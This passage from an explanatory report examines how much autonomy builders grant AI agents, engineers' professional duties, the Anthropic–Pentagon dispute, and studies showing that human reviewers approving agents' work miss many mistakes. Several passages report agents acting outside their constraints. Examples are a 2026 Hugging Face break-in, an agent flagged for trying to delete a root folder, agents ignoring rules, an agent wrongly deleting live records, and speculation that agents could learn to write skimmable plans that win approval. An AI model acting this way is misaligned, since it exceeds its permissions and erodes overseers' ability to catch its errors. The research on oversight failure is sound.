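Defenders can reply that hardly anyone builds full autonomy in the narrower sense. Most commercial agents have restricted permissions or some other limit, so a ban would change little. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face weakens this reply, because the agents responsible had limits too and acted outside them. If a model can get past a constraint, whether it is fully autonomous depends on how well the constraint works, and its builder may discover a flaw only after the model has exploited it. Mitchell and colleagues had already warned that an agent might devise a process that overrides a guardrail.

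*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy from capability, which suggests another reply. A company can build a model that is able to write code and refuse only to run it without limits. This is sensible for a company that runs its own agents, but a company that releases the model for others to download can't rely on them to make the same choice.

Limiting what an agent can do may also be safer than relying on a tired operator to check it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes keeping a human in the loop as often impractical because of automation bias and the speed of some decisions. It recommends sandboxing to make agents easier to oversee. At the distributor, the hurried reader of the 300 deletions would approve the permanent deletion of 36 live records. An agent that could only hide records, at most fifty a night, might make the same forty mistakes over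 six nights, but staff would have a month to reverse each one.

Two of the four researchers have since strengthened this reply. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. The user loses practice, has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's plan, and after enough requests stops reading what she approves. If developers then use her approvals to train the agent, it could learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi don't claim to have observed this last step.

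Operator fatigue is a bigger problem for builders who want a person to approve every step. The 2025 paper calls only for people to keep some control, and a database account that can't delete records is a form of control. The 2026 paper also recommends restricting what agents may do without approval, so that reviewers can save their attention for decisions that need it. It suggests giving reviewers regular breaks and planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether they notice.

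Refusing to build fully autonomous AI could mean giving up some benefits. Supporters of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, hope that it will help solve problems such as climate change and hunger, and some researchers expect that it would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that humans should always keep some control, even over such a system. They would apparently want this control even if the system became more reliable than the people controlling it, and they don't explain how much benefit they would give up for it.

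### What the professional codes require

An engineer who refuses to build something can cite a professional code of ethics as well as her own conscience. The Association for Computing Machinery's code counts the "unjustified destruction" of information as a harm (ACM, 2018). Members must consider how their decisions could affect other people, and must undo or reduce any harm they cause by accident.

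The ACM code asks for "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. If engineers can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess them frequently as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. They must also report signs of danger. If managers don't act, engineers may need to "blow the whistle", but the code cautions that careless reports can do harm and tells engineers to assess the situation first.

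Members of the IEEE, a professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, agree to put the public's safety, health and welfare first. They promise to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment, to give realistic estimates, and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation.

Suppose an engineer at the software firm finds in testing that 13 per cent of the maintenance agent's deletions are wrong. She clearly should tell her managers, and the firm should tell its customers, because ACM requires full disclosure of a system's limitations to the appropriate parties. If the agent later deletes live records, those responsible should help to restore them.

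Neither code settles whether the agent should wait for approval. The distributor wanted 260 of the deletions, but the other forty destroyed information it needed. The firm can predict how often the agent will be wrong but not which suppliers it will affect, so the engineer could argue that the risk is predictable or that it isn't. If the risk isn't predictable, ACM requires frequent reassessment, and either a nightly check by the clerk or a monthly review by the firm might satisfy that. If the risk is predictable, a passage about security says that where harm is predictable or unavoidable, "the best option may be to not implement the system", but "may" leaves the decision to her. The IEEE's duty to disclose dangers doesn't help much either, since a missing supplier account is a commercial problem and probably not a danger to the public.

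One of ACM's fictional teaching cases is similar to hers. A medical researcher named Quinn finds a bug that makes a tool treat several people's records as one person's. Quinn's team gives the bug low priority because it expected some false matches anyway. ACM's analysis focuses on whether publishing the tool's code could expose people's identities, and gives little guidance on how many false matches a team may accept. ACM says its code of ethics is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems", so it is unfair to expect the code to give a number.

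In ACM's *Automated Active Response Weaponry*, another invented case, a maker of autonomous vehicles arms them with tear gas and later agrees to add lethal weapons for several governments. Some of its engineers resign and plan to speak publicly, and the company sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. ACM concludes that the engineers would be right under its code to expose the danger. It also concludes that the lawsuit is justified and that the engineers must accept the consequences, which could include paying damages.

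### The dispute over autonomous weapons

In February 2026 Anthropic refused a request over autonomous weapons from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department was already using the company's Claude models for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, and now insisted on a contract that allowed "any lawful use".

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. According to Amodei, the Department threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its safeguards against these uses. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot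 in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw "virtually no progress" on either use in new contract language from the Department.

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI wasn't reliable enough and proper guardrails didn't exist, but he didn't oppose them in principle. He called partially autonomous weapons vital and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He offered to work with the Department on reliability, but says it didn't accept. He might therefore agree to supply fully autonomous weapons one day, whereas Mitchell and colleagues want humans to keep some control however good the technology becomes.

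OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department soon afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Department may use its AI for all lawful purposes, consistent with operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, and keeps its own safeguards running. The company says these arrangements will let it check that nobody crosses its red lines.

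OpenAI describes those red lines more strictly than the contract does. In *OpenAI's statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, published by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the company rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract prohibits this only where some rule requires human control, and one of the rules cited in the text OpenAI published is a directive the Department itself wrote. OpenAI claimed that the contract locks in current law, but Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that it apparently doesn't. If they are right, a change of law or policy could weaken the contractual limit, and OpenAI would depend more on its technical limits.

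Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware and operations in OpenAI's robotics division, resigned in March over how the company made its Pentagon deal. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) quotes her as saying that "lethal autonomy without human authorization" and surveillance without judicial oversight deserved more deliberation. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security. In a post quoted in The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*, she complained that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined".

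She objected to a rushed decision, and her posts don't claim that OpenAI had agreed to build autonomous weapons, though a headline can easily make her position sound stronger than it was. eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal* quotes a later post in which she called the matter "a governance concern first and foremost". OpenAI told The Decoder that she had not been in charge of all its robotics work (*OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal*, 2026).

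The Department also had a serious case. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that it needed the flexibility to use commercial AI in all lawful operations. On this view, elected governments and their commanders decide how to fight, and a software supplier should not have a veto. Amodei accepted part of this when he wrote that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions. A refusal at the wrong moment could also lead to deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the government's evidence in court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

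The philosopher Erich Riesen goes further in *The moral case for the development and use of autonomous weapon systems* (2022). He argues that weapons able to follow the laws of war reliably would spare soldiers psychological and moral harm as well as physical danger. His argument depends on the reliability that Amodei says current AI lacks, so the two could agree about what to build today.

The Department's position is close to the view that the customer decides and answers for the result. That view is stronger here than in the distributor's case, because a government has a public mandate that a parts company doesn't. But the people a weapon might hit by mistake have not consented, and the supplier may know more than a commander about how its model fails. A supplier with that knowledge has good reason to refuse a use for which it considers the model unreliable, even if it has no right to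 decide military policy.

After Anthropic refused, the Department excluded it in March as a supply chain risk under two laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a California court overturned one exclusion in August, partly because it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law doesn't require hostile intent, and found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy.

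Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, but the Department told MeriTalk that it had stopped using the company's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic kept its own models out of a use it thought unsafe, but it couldn't stop the Department from buying AI elsewhere. It's hard to know from outside whether Anthropic's stand led OpenAI to ask for stricter terms than it otherwise would have.

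### Whether engineers can act on the duty

Anthropic survived losing a customer, but an engineer who refuses may lose her only income. She also has to recognise the problem before she can refuse. The best-known experiment on whether a code of ethics helps with this found no effect. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios. They told some participants to consider the ACM code and compared their answers with a control group's.

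The study can't rule out a small effect, and its participants responded to a written scenario with no risk to their jobs. A code might also help in ways the experiment didn't measure. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quotes a young programmer who said after reading the 2018 version that "Now I know what to tell my boss" if a similar request came up. This programmer already knew the earlier request was wrong and wanted some authority behind a refusal. One remark, reported by people who promoted the code, is weak evidence, but it describes a more realistic use for a code than changing someone's mind.

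In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied what happens after engineers recognise a problem. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which included military work and surveillance. Many had tried to act, but insecure jobs and their employers' incentives limited what they could do. Even fairly powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns. The researchers recommend helping engineers build collective power, because spotting the problem was often not the main difficulty. The study covered software engineers in general, so engineers who build agents may have more or less influence.

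More recent evidence is limited. *Exploring How AI Engineers Perceive and Develop Translational Ethical Competency* (Ali, Zhu and Kim, 2026) reports on the study's first twelve interviews with engineers who design AI systems. The preliminary finding is that they consider ethical questions largely through their organisation's policies. This fits Roberts and Zarrin's interviews, in which many builders talked about company policy and business practice. If the finding holds, an employer's rules may matter more than a professional code, and engineers will have little support when the rules themselves are the problem.

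Engineers have sometimes had more success acting together. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In 2025, however, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and Michigan Public reports that federal agencies turned to Google as well as OpenAI during the dispute with Anthropic.

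An engineer who reports a danger has limited legal protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers employees who assess or manage critical safety risks at the developers of the largest AI models. It bars their employers from punishing them for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not statements to the press.

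The EU's AI Act extends European whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of its rules. But its human oversight requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so a builder who ignores them isn't breaching the Act.

The California act would not protect the engineer at the software firm, because her employer builds on another company's model and forty missing supplier records are far from a catastrophe. Other employment laws might protect her if she reported something illegal, but selling an agent that deletes records without asking is probably legal. If her manager decides to ship the agent anyway, she can put her objection in writing, ask for other work or resign.

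## What decides how much autonomy engineers grant?

Engineers usually settle how much an agent does alone through small choices, such as picking a default, copying a permission or leaving a confirmation screen for the next release. Employers and lawmakers might hope that engineers who expect to answer for the result will choose cautiously. Two groups of researchers published evidence on this in 2026. Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft how much of their own work they would hand to an AI. Lee, He and colleagues, in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed developers at IBM who build agents for other people.

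### How much of their own work developers would hand over

Choudhuri and colleagues emailed 8,000 developers, and 1,193 replied. Respondents chose the kinds of work that made up most of their jobs, such as writing code or planning. They rated each task involved by how valuable it was, how far they identified with it, how accountable they felt for the outcome, and how much mental effort it took. They then described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle.

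The researchers divided the answers by task, which gave them 1,535 responses. Three AI models from different companies followed fixed rules to rate each response by the highest level of autonomy its writer would tolerate on the five-level scale, and the researchers used the majority rating. Two researchers then coded the answers of 67 participants, and their ratings closely matched the models' and each other's.

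In 74 per cent of the responses, the developer either did the work herself or let the AI's work take effect only after she signed off. In 10 per cent she would let the AI decide but keep a veto, and in 16 per cent she accepted full automation. Surprisingly few of the people who gave up the sign-off wanted a veto instead. The coding may explain part of this. One answer coded as full automation imagined tests that a product manager could describe and "AI handles it", which doesn't rule out somebody looking at the results.

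The 74 per cent figure may also be slightly too high. About 8 per cent of the responses fell between two levels, and the researchers counted those at the lower one. They dropped 412 developers whose written answers were blank or uninformative, nearly half of those who had passed every other check. The developers who explained their views may have held stronger ones than those who were dropped.

Developers set different limits on autonomy for different work. For coding, testing and running systems, the median response was level 3, where the AI does the work and a person approves it. For design and planning it was level 2, because developers thought a mistake there could derail a whole project. The median was also level 2 for a mixed group of tasks that included learning, talking to clients and mentoring, which one developer called "a human thing".

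### How much felt accountability mattered

Choudhuri and colleagues used odds ratios to report how each rating related to the autonomy a developer accepted. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. In this study, an odds ratio is the number by which the odds multiply when a rating rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread around their average. A ratio below 1 means the event becomes less likely, and a ratio of 1 means no change.

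For felt accountability at the action boundary, the odds ratio was 0.82 per standard deviation. If a developer has a 50 per cent chance of letting an AI produce the work on a task for which she feels averagely accountable, that chance would fall to about 45 per cent on a similar task for which she feels one standard deviation more accountable. At two standard deviations, it would be about 40 per cent.

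The table gives the ratios at both boundaries, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Factor | Odds of letting the AI do the work (action boundary) | Odds of giving up the required sign-off (decision boundary) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling accountable for the task | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.98) | 0.91 (0.76 to 1.09) |
| Identifying with the task | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.07) | 0.78 (0.64 to 0.95) |
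| Mental demands of the task | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) | 1.20 (1.05 to 1.42) |
| Experience with AI | 1.27 (1.00 to 1.61) | 1.29 (1.01 to 1.65) |
| Tolerance of risk | 1.40 (1.00 to 1.96) | 1.46 (1.03 to 2.07) |

Developers who felt most accountable for a task were less willing to let an AI do it, but not detectably less willing to give up their sign-off. Accountability had no statistically significant effect at that decision boundary, or on the overall level of autonomy developers accepted. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes developers will keep their sign-off because they feel accountable, since the overnight agent did its damage after the distributor had given up sign-off.

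Other factors mattered more at the decision boundary. Across all responses, developers would give up the sign-off 26 per cent of the time. For a developer starting at that average, identifying more strongly with the task lowers the chance to about 22 per cent, a more demanding task raises it to about 30 per cent, and being more comfortable with risk raises it to about 34 per cent. One developer who loved coding would still hand it over completely because "there is simply too much work to do". The value of a task made no detectable difference at either boundary, although the researchers had expected developers to guard their most important work.

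Choudhuri and colleagues compare the two boundaries to a pair of canal locks, with accountability as the first gate and identity as the second. The data support this only loosely. Accountability's ratio of 0.82 at the first boundary falls well inside its interval at the second, so its effect could be much the same at both. The researchers don't report testing the difference directly, which they would need to do to show that the effects differ.

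Everything they measured, including the type of task, explained about 7 per cent of the variation in the overall level of autonomy. Once they allowed for each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy, the figure rose to 49 per cent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, studied how much autonomy developers actually grant and also found that it varied far more between developers than between activities. If a company relies on its engineers' sense of responsibility, the amount of autonomy granted will therefore depend heavily on which engineer gets the job.

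### Signing off and answering later

Some of the written answers help explain why accountable developers prefer suggestions to finished work. One developer wrote of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". If approving work makes her responsible for something she didn't help shape, she may reasonably prefer to do it herself. To her, approval looked more like accepting blame than keeping control, though builders who add approval gates assume that signing off gives the responsible person control.

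Choudhuri and colleagues also worry about when developers have to answer for the work. A developer who must sign off answers before the work takes effect, but one with an optional veto may not look at it until something breaks, which they call "deferred answerability". They cite earlier research in which people who expected to justify a decision thought about it more carefully, while people who had to justify it only after learning the result tended to defend it. They recommend that developers answer for how they reviewed the work as well as for what they shipped. Under that rule, the distributor's engineer would have to explain how she responded to the agent's alerts, but the agent sent none. The recommendation is sensible, but the survey didn't test it.

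The survey also can't establish what causes what. Feeling accountable may make a developer keep the AI out of a task, or she may feel accountable for the task because she has always done it by hand. The answers are stated preferences, and they all come from one company that encourages its staff to use AI.

A study of Microsoft's product managers gives some support to the link with accountability. For *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*, Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 managers and interviewed fifteen. Managers considered whether a task fitted their idea of their role and whether they would have to answer for the outcome, but their colleagues' expectations and the company's priorities also influenced them. If the same is true of engineers, an employer can strengthen or weaken their sense of responsibility, for example by telling them that nobody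 will ask how they checked the work.

### The risks that builders noticed

Microsoft's developers and product managers were deciding about their own work, while the 35 people Lee and colleagues interviewed at IBM were deciding for customers, on products ranging from customer support to banking. All 35 had already tried to deal with an agent's risks, so they probably thought about risk more than most builders do.

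Before the interview, each participant chose from a list of eight principles the three that raised the most concern for their product, and rated how relevant the associated risks were. The interviewer randomly selected five of the relevant risks and asked the participant to rank them by importance for that agent and explain the order. Participants then picked one risk that their team had tried to reduce and drew a bow-tie diagram, a method from safety-critical industries. The risk goes in the middle, its possible causes go on the left with preventive controls that stop them from leading to the risk, and its consequences go on the right with protective controls that limit the harm once the risk has occurred.

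For the risk that the maintenance agent removes a live supplier, part of the diagram might look like this.

| Side of the bow-tie | Cause or consequence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Two branches trade under one name | Preventive: match tax numbers and delivery addresses as well as names |
| Left | The agent inherits permission to delete | Preventive: give it a new account that can only mark records |
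| Right | Orders to the supplier fail | Protective: alert the buyers and restore the record at once |
| Right | The supplier asks what happened | Protective: keep a log that a member of staff can explain |

The exercise is useful because builders must say what they would do after the first control has failed. Participants also had to name controls they had applied and describe the difficulties and trade-offs.

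They chose some principles far more often than others. The paper's list of participants shows that 24 chose performance and testing, 20 transparency, 19 reliability and safety, 18 privacy and security, and 17 accountability. Only three chose human, social and environmental wellbeing, and two each chose fairness and human-centred values. About half of these builders therefore considered accountability a main concern, more than the low ratings practitioners gave it in the survey by Jakesch and colleagues might suggest.

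In the interviews, 19 participants talked about inaccurate results, which can multiply when an agent takes many steps. Sixteen talked about actions that nobody could explain or trace, and 14 about leaks of confidential information. Ten worried about the tools and data that an agent could reach. At one product team, cybersecurity staff had flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", which contains everything else on a computer. Eight feared that an agent would break its rules, which teams often write as instructions that the model may not follow.

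Lee and colleagues conclude that builders paid less attention to wider harms such as lost jobs and lost privacy. The evidence for this is good for jobs but weaker for privacy, because many participants chose the privacy principle and talked about leaks. Some of them, though, seem to have cared about leaks mainly because their clients did.

We also learn very little about how seriously builders take failures of human oversight, such as a clerk approving whatever the agent proposes. The list put the risk of users relying too much on an agent under human-centred values, and participants rated only the risks that belonged to their three chosen principles. At most two of the 35 participants could therefore have ranked that risk.

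### Why business consequences came first

When participants explained their rankings, 14 said they considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its job. Thirteen considered whether users would stop trusting or using the agent, and 12 considered how badly it could fail after release. Eleven considered whether it could break the law, and nine considered whether the risk affected a client's concerns or the company's current plans. One builder ranked repeated, unnecessary actions highly because they would frustrate users. Another put personal data near the top because clients always asked about it.

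Putting product quality first doesn't imply bad intent, since it can also protect users. A wrong answer from a banking agent is a quality problem for the builder and a loss for the account holder, so preventing it helps both. The priority matters when a risk to users is not a pressing problem for the product. One participant gave a low priority to the risk that someone would exploit users' trust in the agent, because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". The interviewer may have encouraged such answers by asking how important each risk was for the product rather than for the people it might harm.

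Builders also tended to rank a risk higher if nobody yet knew how to fix it, and lower if a fix was easy or they already trusted the system. One worried little about agents inventing tool calls, partly because the larger models no longer did so. That may be a sound judgement about today's error rate, but a builder who reasons this way will worry less as the model improves, even if the customer is about to give the agent more valuable things that it could damage.

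### When builders left a risk alone

Twenty-two of the 35 said that safeguards added engineering work, because engineers have to build them and then maintain them as attacks and models change. Twelve said that safeguards made the agent perform worse, and six said that the extra checks took too much time or computing. Ten said that other business priorities came before safeguards. One of these, a research scientist working on a sales agent, said that with few engineers available the team had "prioritized other functionalities first". Safeguards are hard to prioritize because they take up engineers' time now, and nobody sees the accidents they prevent.

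Nine participants put off safeguards because of time pressure, especially when the product or underlying model changed faster than they could test protections for it. This problem also occurs outside work on agents. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of how professionals perceive AI bias, practitioners said they often "move fast and scale" even when this conflicted with their ideals of fairness.

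Deadlines also affect the people who supervise finished agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described almost abandoning review under delivery pressure, and another often approved requests with little thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". Deadlines can therefore weaken oversight both when an agent is built and when it is used. The software firm might postpone its alert system to meet a release date because it expects the customer to check the agent's work, and the customer's clerk might then skip the check to finish before the month-end payments.

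Fifteen of the IBM participants said that somebody else was at least partly responsible for a risk. An AI engineer whose product answered questions about credit cards said that mistakes were intolerable because the field is regulated and errors "could cost the users heavily". But the engineer felt responsible for only part of preventing that harm. The engineer said, "I'm the tech guy", thought the organisation was responsible if the agent's results were not reproducible, and said regulatory concerns were "not really my concern".

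Agents often combine parts from several teams, and eight participants found it hard to say who was responsible for what an agent did. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's makers had no plans to fix soon, so the team had to look for a workaround. An engineer in that position may feel responsible but can't repair the code. Widder, Zhen and colleagues similarly found that software engineers have limited power to act on their concerns.

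Participants also disagreed about whether the customer's staff are to blame when an agent fails. One, who had built an agent for the public sector, called it "just a tool for the office worker" and suggested that the worker was to blame if it worked badly. The same participant warned that an agent can violate its rules, so its constraints "are not really constraints". It is hard to see how an office worker could be held responsible for limits that the builder didn't trust. Another participant wanted to separate the agent's failures from the user's, because a company wouldn't want to fire an employee for something the agent did.

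### Why safer agents were less agentic

Seven participants limited an agent's autonomy by having a person confirm, approve or revise its actions. One agent asked for confirmation before running a function that deleted a policy, and another let users change its plan for dealing with a customer's problem. A third builder added checks partway through long tasks so that users could steer the agent without having to "wait for an hour before getting any feedback". These checks served more to save users' time than to make anyone answerable. Seven is a minimum, since each participant analysed the controls for only one risk and may have used approval elsewhere.

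More participants restricted the agent itself. Fifteen made its behaviour more predictable, eight limited the tools it could use or how it could use them, and five gave it easier goals. One software developer replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, because the agent could adapt to whatever users asked. This made the results harder to repeat, and the developer later described the product as a "predefined workflow". Another complained that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the agent becomes.

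According to Lee and colleagues, the central tension in the work is that a company makes a product more agentic to sell it, which creates new risks that its developers then reduce by making the product less agentic. The tension is real, but not every control makes a product less agentic. Logs and undo buttons don't stop an agent from doing anything, and some of the access controls used by nine participants gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it.

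Seventeen participants also worried that controls worked inconsistently, often because the control was itself an AI model, such as a second agent that checked the first. Thirteen said that good controls for agents did not exist yet. One, whose team relied on a disclaimer about possible mistakes, called it "a crappy solution".

Builders elsewhere have limited their agents for similar reasons. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and analysed survey answers about 86 agents in use or on trial. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that was inside a sandbox. In the survey, 68 per cent of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Builders said they set such limits to keep the agents reliable. Asked for their top priority in development, 38 per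 cent named technical performance, which included reliability, and 3 per cent named governance.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, so the step counts may already be out of date. Builders' reasons for keeping a person involved are more informative than those counts. If they do it because the agent often fails, they have less reason to continue as models become more reliable. An accountable person might still be needed for rare failures, since 299 correct deletions don't help the supplier whose record was deleted by mistake. Pan and colleagues think that builders may keep human involvement as a lasting design principle, but we can't tell from one year of interviews whether they will.

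### What each group will give up

The developers at Microsoft were generally willing to stop producing routine work themselves if they could still approve it. They accepted spending time on approval in return for control over work that many of them enjoyed. They were much less willing to give up judgement, mentoring or the parts of the job they identified with. Heavy demands could change this trade-off, since they left developers with less time for approval.

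Builders at IBM accepted a narrower or slower agent when the alternative was a failure that a client would notice. They also accepted a risk when a safeguard would delay the product, make it less useful or require another team's help. When a builder adds an approval gate, the customer's staff have to spend time on the approvals, and the builder may lose the customer to a rival product that doesn't require them. The same sense of responsibility therefore has different consequences for a builder than for a developer.

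Neither group of researchers watched anyone grant autonomy. Choudhuri and colleagues recorded what developers said they would accept but didn't check the permissions on their machines. Lee and colleagues relied on what builders said about their products, without inspecting the products, comparing their defaults or following what happened to customers. They also didn't measure how accountable each builder felt, so we can't tell from their interviews whether the builders who felt most accountable shipped the most cautious agents. A researcher could test this by asking builders to choose default settings for the same agent, after telling half of them that they would have to explain any loss to the customer in person.

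Until someone does, client questions and regulation are the better-supported ways to influence builders, because participants at IBM said both led them to give a risk more priority. Before buying, the distributor could have asked each vendor whether its agent could delete a record without approval, and chosen one that couldn't. The software firm would then have had a commercial reason to build the approval gate, whichever engineer it had assigned to the work.

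## Does human approval catch mistakes?

An approval gate would have protected the distributor only if the person approving the deletions had noticed that forty of the 300 records belonged to live suppliers. Surveys and interviews can show how developers approve an agent's work, but researchers can measure how many mistakes people catch only if they know where the mistakes are. Two experiments published in 2026 met that condition, and in both, people let a large share of the mistakes through.

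### Why people make poor monitors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating the routine part of a job turns the people who did it into monitors and takes away the practice they would need to step in when the machine fails. Wu and colleagues apply her argument to coding agents and cite her further point that people become less practised at catching failures as failures become rarer. Automation therefore leaves people with monitoring, which they do badly and may do worse as the machine improves.

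Suppose the maintenance agent improves from forty mistakes in 300 deletions to three. A clerk who spends thirty seconds on each record used to come across a mistake about every four minutes. Now she comes across one every fifty minutes, and after so many correct records she expects the next to be correct too. She may well start to miss most of the mistakes. But even if she missed all three, only three wrong deletions would go through, compared with twenty if she had caught half of the original forty. A worse agent would therefore not be preferable, though Bainbridge's argument is still a good reason not to rely on the clerk.

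Automation bias, the over-reliance that Article 14 of the AI Act mentions, leads people to accept a system's answer instead of looking for evidence themselves. The clerk shows this bias if she sees that two records have different delivery addresses but approves the deletion anyway because the agent is usually right. Complacency is a related habit, in which she stops opening the records at all. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research which found that reliability made people monitor automation less, and that trust and workload affected how much they relied on it. One of the 12 regular AI users they interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

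Approving an agent's work without checking it can be reasonable, because checking takes time and usually finds nothing when the agent is good. But a person who stops checking also stops collecting the evidence she would need to know when to start again.

### What supervisors do before, during and after a run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

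Much of the supervision happened before the agent started. Developers wrote files of standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and broke large jobs into pieces small enough to test. They also drafted plans with the agent and corrected them before it wrote any code. Some did much less, and one had kept the default settings. In the 2026 survey, about half of respondents said they set limits in advance.

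The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent once it was running. They gave it short tasks and could wait for the result, and some suspected trouble only when a run took unusually long. One found that an agent seldom recovered after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. In the later survey, 69 per cent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, while 40 per cent let it run with little monitoring. People may have become more watchful as agents took on longer tasks, or their behaviour may have changed little, since someone willing to interrupt an agent isn't necessarily watching it.

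Developers did most of their checking after the agent had changed the code. They read the changes, ran tests and asked for corrections. Each correction could alter other parts of the code, so they felt they had to review everything again. They found this slow because there was a lot of code and they hadn't written it. One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

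To get through the work, developers took four shortcuts. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed the changes, or the agent's summary of them, for anything odd. And when they didn't know the subject, they trusted the agent, sometimes after checking that a second agent agreed.

Each shortcut works only if the mistake shows up in what the developer looks at. At the distributor, the developer would have seen "remove duplicate suppliers" in the plan, which was correct, and 300 removals in the summary. A test for suppliers with the same name would have passed because the agent had deleted the branches. Trusting the agent in areas the developer doesn't know well is probably the riskiest of the four shortcuts, because developers then check least where they are least able to notice a mistake.

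Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. They are probably right, because nobody can read everything an agent produces and still save time by using it. But we can't tell from the interviews how many faults developers missed when they took these shortcuts.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 48 per cent said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." These answers are inexact, since 70 per cent of the same respondents said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions.

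More encouragingly for anyone who wants human approval before deletions, 77 per cent said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64 per cent said the same of unexpected requests. The paper also cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the requests may deserve approval.

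### Careful with code, less careful with actions

A developer who supervises a coding agent has to check both the code it writes and the actions it takes while writing it. The agent can delete data by running a command, or expose a password by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the finished code. Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about both the code and the actions.

The survey received 583 responses in August and September 2026, 492 through social media and referrals and 91 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The researchers kept 203. They first removed 122 that were incomplete, duplicated, ineligible or otherwise unusable, including five whose senders identified themselves as bots or language models. They then removed 251 from people who had finished the questionnaire in under 13 minutes, though it was meant to take 20 to 30. Finally, they read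 38 suspicious responses by hand and excluded seven, one of which included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:".

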